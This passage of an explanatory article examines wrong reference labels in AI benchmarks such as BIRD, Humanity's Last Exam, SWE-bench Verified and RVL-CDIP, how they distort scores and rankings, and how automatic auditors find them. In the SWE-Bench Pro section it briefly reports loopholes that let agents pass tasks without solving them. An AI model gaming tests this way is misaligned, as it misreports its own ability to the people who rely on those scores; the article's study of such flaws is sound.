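| Jin and colleagues | an AI agent wrote a report on each question, then an expert reviewed it | 52.8% |

Chance can't explain this spread, because the interval for the random sample excludes all three of the other figures. The lowest figure is best read as a minimum, because it divides 106 confirmed errors by all 1,534 questions and so counts any error the models missed as a correct label.

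The auditors also defined errors differently. One BIRD question asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. The stored query returns a single account, although several clients tie. If BIRD's database had contained no tie, the query would have returned the right result. An auditor who checks only results would then accept it, while one who checks the logic would call it wrong because it would fail on a database with a tie. SQLDriller generates small databases to expose hidden faults like this, which probably accounts for much of its higher figure.

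Some questions are faulty even if the SQL is reasonable. "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" could refer to one school's average or to the average across a district's schools. *SALUS* collected 166 errors from its random sample and from the maintainers' corrections. Of these, 134 were wrong queries, and the other 32 came from ambiguous questions, inconsistent data, mistaken assumptions or false hints. An auditor who checks only the SQL may accept many of those 32.

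The audits didn't all cover the same questions, either. The highest figure comes from Mini-Dev, a smaller version of BIRD. Comparing these percentages can't show whether BIRD is getting better or worse, which would require two audits that used the same definition.

### Expert questions that nobody had fully solved

Experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and reviewers with graduate degrees approved them. The reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that presents the benchmark, says they were "not expected to verify the full accuracy of each provided solution rationale".

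The builders also ran two audits before release. In each, students from leading US universities solved 200 questions in full. Organizers, question writers and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first audit, the builders revised or removed questions with similar faults. They estimated the final expert disagreement rate at 15.4%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, later reported that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. In response, the builders reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and flagged about 18%. They note that the share rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. So most of the gap between 18% and 29% could come from the rule for counting objections.

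Neither rule is clearly better. The builders describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that proved essential for confirming an answer. A majority vote can overrule such a lone expert, whether they accept or reject the answer.

The builders also argue that some answers come from the question writer's own laboratory experience, so outsiders can't easily confirm them from the literature. This may be true, but it conflicts with the paper's claim that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If outside experts have no way to confirm an answer, auditors can't tell whether it is a mistake. In 2026, another team released HLE-Verified, a re-checked version of the benchmark.

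The way the builders selected hard questions probably made the problem worse. They sent a question to human review only if leading models failed to give the stored answer. A correct response won't match a wrong stored answer, so nearly every question with a wrong stored answer gets through. The builders logged more than 70,000 submission attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If only 3% of the 70,000 had a wrong stored answer and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Any builder who keeps only the questions that models get wrong will concentrate errors in this way and should expect to need a stricter human check afterwards.

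### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, each taken from a real project. A system writes a fix, and the benchmark runs tests to see if the fix works, so the tests serve as the reference label. OpenAI released this set in 2024 as a human-screened version of an older benchmark, to remove problems that were impossible to solve.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%) that models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because they looked suspicious, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the full set would be faulty.

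In one example that OpenAI gives, the original programmers fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The problem description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the fault described will fail. In another, the tests import a function by the name that the original programmers gave it, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests can run. A person who compares the description with the original fix could easily miss this, because the original fix passes.

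Models can pass a problem even when its tests are faulty. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. One likely reason is that models saw the original fixes in training, so the faulty tests reward them for remembering details such as a required function name. OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

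OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A repaired edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), used audits by AI agents and decisions by engineers to repair or retire 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). The repairs also closed loopholes that let agents pass without solving the problem, so this figure is not the share of tasks that had wrong answers. After the repairs, the leading systems solved almost every task.

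### Reviewing 400,000 pages

The largest of these audits covers RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page belongs to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven volunteer undergraduates looked at every page over about two years. The project lead reviewed every page that a student rejected or was unsure about, and a sample of the accepted pages.

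One audit team found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a benchmark that sorts document pages into 16 categories. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the categories. Of all pages, 3.8% belonged in a different category and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters. Of the pages labeled as letters that the team moved to another category, 84% were memos.

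The original release didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote definitions and revised them as the students found difficult cases. Some labels are therefore wrong only under rules written years later. Larson and Leach say the line between letters and memos is often unclear. The students' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages had a kappa of 0.74, which is good but leaves room for doubt at that boundary.

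The same researchers had estimated the error rate in 2023 from a sample of 16,000 training pages. The estimate from the sample was 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0% for the same part of the dataset, both excluding pages that fit several categories. The gap is about twice the sample's margin of error. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category learn to spot problems that aren't visible in a sample. For example, press releases appear under both news articles and presentations, and nobody noticed how inconsistent the labels were until they had seen many of each.

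### What wrong labels do to scores

Let w be the share of labels that are wrong, A a model's true accuracy, and m the chance that it gives the stored answer when that answer is wrong. If wrongly labeled items are about as hard as the rest, then

score = (1 − w)A + w × m

and the score understates the model's accuracy by w(A − m). The damage depends as much on m as on the number of errors.

MedCalc-Bench tests how well models calculate medical scores for patients. A language model helped produce the reference labels, and a later audit found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The auditors recomputed the labels, and physicians checked 50 cases. The physicians' answers matched 10 of the original labels (20%) and 37 of the recomputed ones (74%). If only about 27% of the original labels were wrong, a random sample of 50 would practically never contain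 40 wrong ones, so either the 50 cases included more doubtful ones than usual or the true error rate is much higher.

The auditors found that the original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points, which is about what the formula predicts. A model is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the stored label, so m is close to zero. With w at 27%, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 16 points, and one that is right 85% of the time loses 23. Better models lose more, so the gaps between models look smaller than they are.

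Bad labels also harmed training. The auditors trained one model on the original labels and another on the recomputed ones, and the model trained on recomputed labels was 13.5 points more accurate on the cases that physicians had labeled.

RVL-CDIP has many errors too, but they lower models' scores much less. The best reported model matches the stored label on 98.8% of test pages. If test pages resemble the rest of the dataset, 3.8% of them have a wrong label even though a correct category was available. The model's output differs from the stored label on only 1.2% of test pages, so it must reproduce at least two thirds of those wrong labels. It can do so because its training pages contained the same kinds of error and because about 35% of test pages have a near-copy in the training set. Larson and Leach corrected the labels and several other defects and retrained 13 models, whose scores rose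 by only 0.9 to 2.9 points.

Systems on BIRD's leaderboard may also have learned its mistakes. With 37% of labels wrong, a system that always wrote the correct query would score about 63%, plus any questions where the faulty query happened to return the right result. The leading systems score above 80%. If the leaderboard's hidden test set has a similar error rate, they must match the stored result on nearly half of the faulty questions. The four general-purpose models that *SALUS* uses match between 55% and 63% of stored results. The leaderboard systems are more elaborate, so probably better, but at this error rate better SQL alone can't explain scores above 80%.

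Wrong labels can reverse a ranking when one system matches them more often than another. Suppose 37% of labels are wrong. System 1 has a true accuracy of 82% and matches 30% of the wrong labels, while system 2 has a true accuracy of 80% and matches 40%. System 1 scores 62.8% and system 2 scores 65.2%, so the less accurate system ranks higher by more than 2 points. In the audit by Jin and colleagues, some systems moved by as many as nine places after the auditors corrected the labels.

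*SALUS* concludes that a gap of less than 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD can't be trusted. The calculation assumes 564 faulty questions. Correcting one of them could change the gap by at most 2/1,534, or 0.13 points, if one system gained the point and the other lost it. If every correction had this maximum effect, in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change would be

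2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.10 points

and a one-sided 95% threshold is 1.645 times that. By this standard, the top system is indistinguishable from the next 20.

This is a worst case, as *SALUS* acknowledges. Similar systems often give the same answer, and then a correction changes both scores equally. If only a fifth of the corrections had the maximum effect and the rest had none, the threshold would be 2.3 points. But the calculation also assumes that errors favor neither system on average. If one system has learned the annotators' habits and the other hasn't, even a gap above 5 points might mislead. So 5 points is a sensible but rough warning threshold for BIRD.

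The hidden test set offers a rough check on how noisy the development scores are. If they were as noisy as *SALUS* assumes in its worst case, the rankings on the two sets should have a correlation of about 0.41, but the actual correlation is 0.664. *SALUS* suggests that both sets may contain the same kinds of error and so reward the same systems. The worst-case assumption may also overstate the noise.

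### How well do automatic auditors work?

People need a long time to find these errors, so several groups have built software to look for them. *SALUS* has four language models write their own query for each question. Then 44 simple rules vote on whether the stored query is correct, or abstain. Some rules compare results, some compare the structure of the queries, and others check whether the query fits the wording of the question, such as whether "how many" leads to a count. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from the pattern of votes. The program uses the 500 questions with the clearest verdicts to learn which language model to trust on which kind of query.

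None of this requires human labels, and it costs about 3 cents per question. *SALUS* reports an F1 of 0.92 on 298 questions, but more than half of those have errors, because the researchers added 98 known errors to their random sample. These additions could only improve the program's precision, since they included no correct labels for it to flag by mistake. On the random sample alone, its F1 was 0.86. It found 62 of the 68 errors, and 15 of its 77 warnings were false.

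This is still a strong result, given that the two PhD students agreed on only 86% of the 298 questions before the professors stepped in. But their labels are the only evidence of how well the program works, and its estimate of 37% for the whole benchmark uses them to correct for false alarms and missed errors. The program is much worse at fixing queries. When it tried to replace 134 wrong ones, 59 of the replacements gave the same result as the human correction.

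An older method, confident learning, did badly at finding label errors in RVL-CDIP. It trains a model on the existing labels, then flags pages where the model confidently predicts a different category. Larson and Leach tried it with 11 models and got estimates that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, whereas people had found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the pages. At best, the method found 23% of these pages, and roughly half of its flags were false alarms.

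The most accurate of the 11 models gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors. This makes sense because a model that has learned to classify certain memos as letters won't flag those memos when they are labeled "letter". Confident learning works when errors are rare and scattered, but these errors were common and followed a pattern. *SALUS* avoids much of this problem because its language models answer each question without learning from BIRD's labels. An error detector trained on CoCoReviewBench's own verdicts would probably find too few errors, since it would learn a systematic bias toward authors instead of flagging it.

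Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, files and scoring rules and wrote a report on any faults. It found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was about 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but over 40% in medicine and AI safety.

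People reviewed 56 of the major findings to check whether they were real. They fully confirmed 73% (exact confidence interval about 60% to 84%) and at least partly confirmed 91%. The reviewers judged reports the agent had already written, so anchoring may have raised both figures.

Reviewing the agent's findings can't show which faults it missed. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, had made on their own. The agent had found 14 of the 21 faults the maintainers fixed, or two thirds. If it finds the same share elsewhere, false alarms and missed faults roughly cancel out, and the share of faulty tasks is about 0.257 × 0.73 / 0.667, or 28%. This estimate is very rough, because the two rates come from different benchmarks and 14 out of 21 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 43% to 85%. The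 agent also read records of AI systems attempting the Terminal-Bench tasks, which it didn't have in the main audit.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent on eight benchmarks, both with and without those records. Without the records, it found a major fault in only about half of the tasks where it found one with them. They see this as substantial overlap, but it also means that a builder who runs such an auditor once, on the task files alone, will miss many of the faults it can find.

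Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This doesn't prove the tasks were faulty, since removing any group of hard tasks would raise the average. The human reviews are better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, people fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings, and the agent had independently flagged both examples in OpenAI's announcement.

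Other auditors look for contradictions between the parts of a task. *AgentSuite* presents COBA, which uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the user's request, the available tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. The paper reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which checks for similar mismatches before a benchmark's release. Wang and colleagues compared BenchGuard with their own agent on two science benchmarks for which people had compiled lists of known faults. Their agent found 15 of the 24 faults in the first benchmark, and BenchGuard found 13. Each found 10 of the 12 in the second.

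These lists of known faults are short because they take a lot of expert work, and they contain only the faults that somebody has noticed. When an automatic auditor finds a new kind of fault, it looks like a false alarm until a person confirms it. Wang and colleagues ran into this with Terminal-Bench 2, where only 58% of the agent's findings matched the maintainers' repairs. But the agent had also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't repaired, and when people examined its findings on seven of these, they fully confirmed 73% of them.
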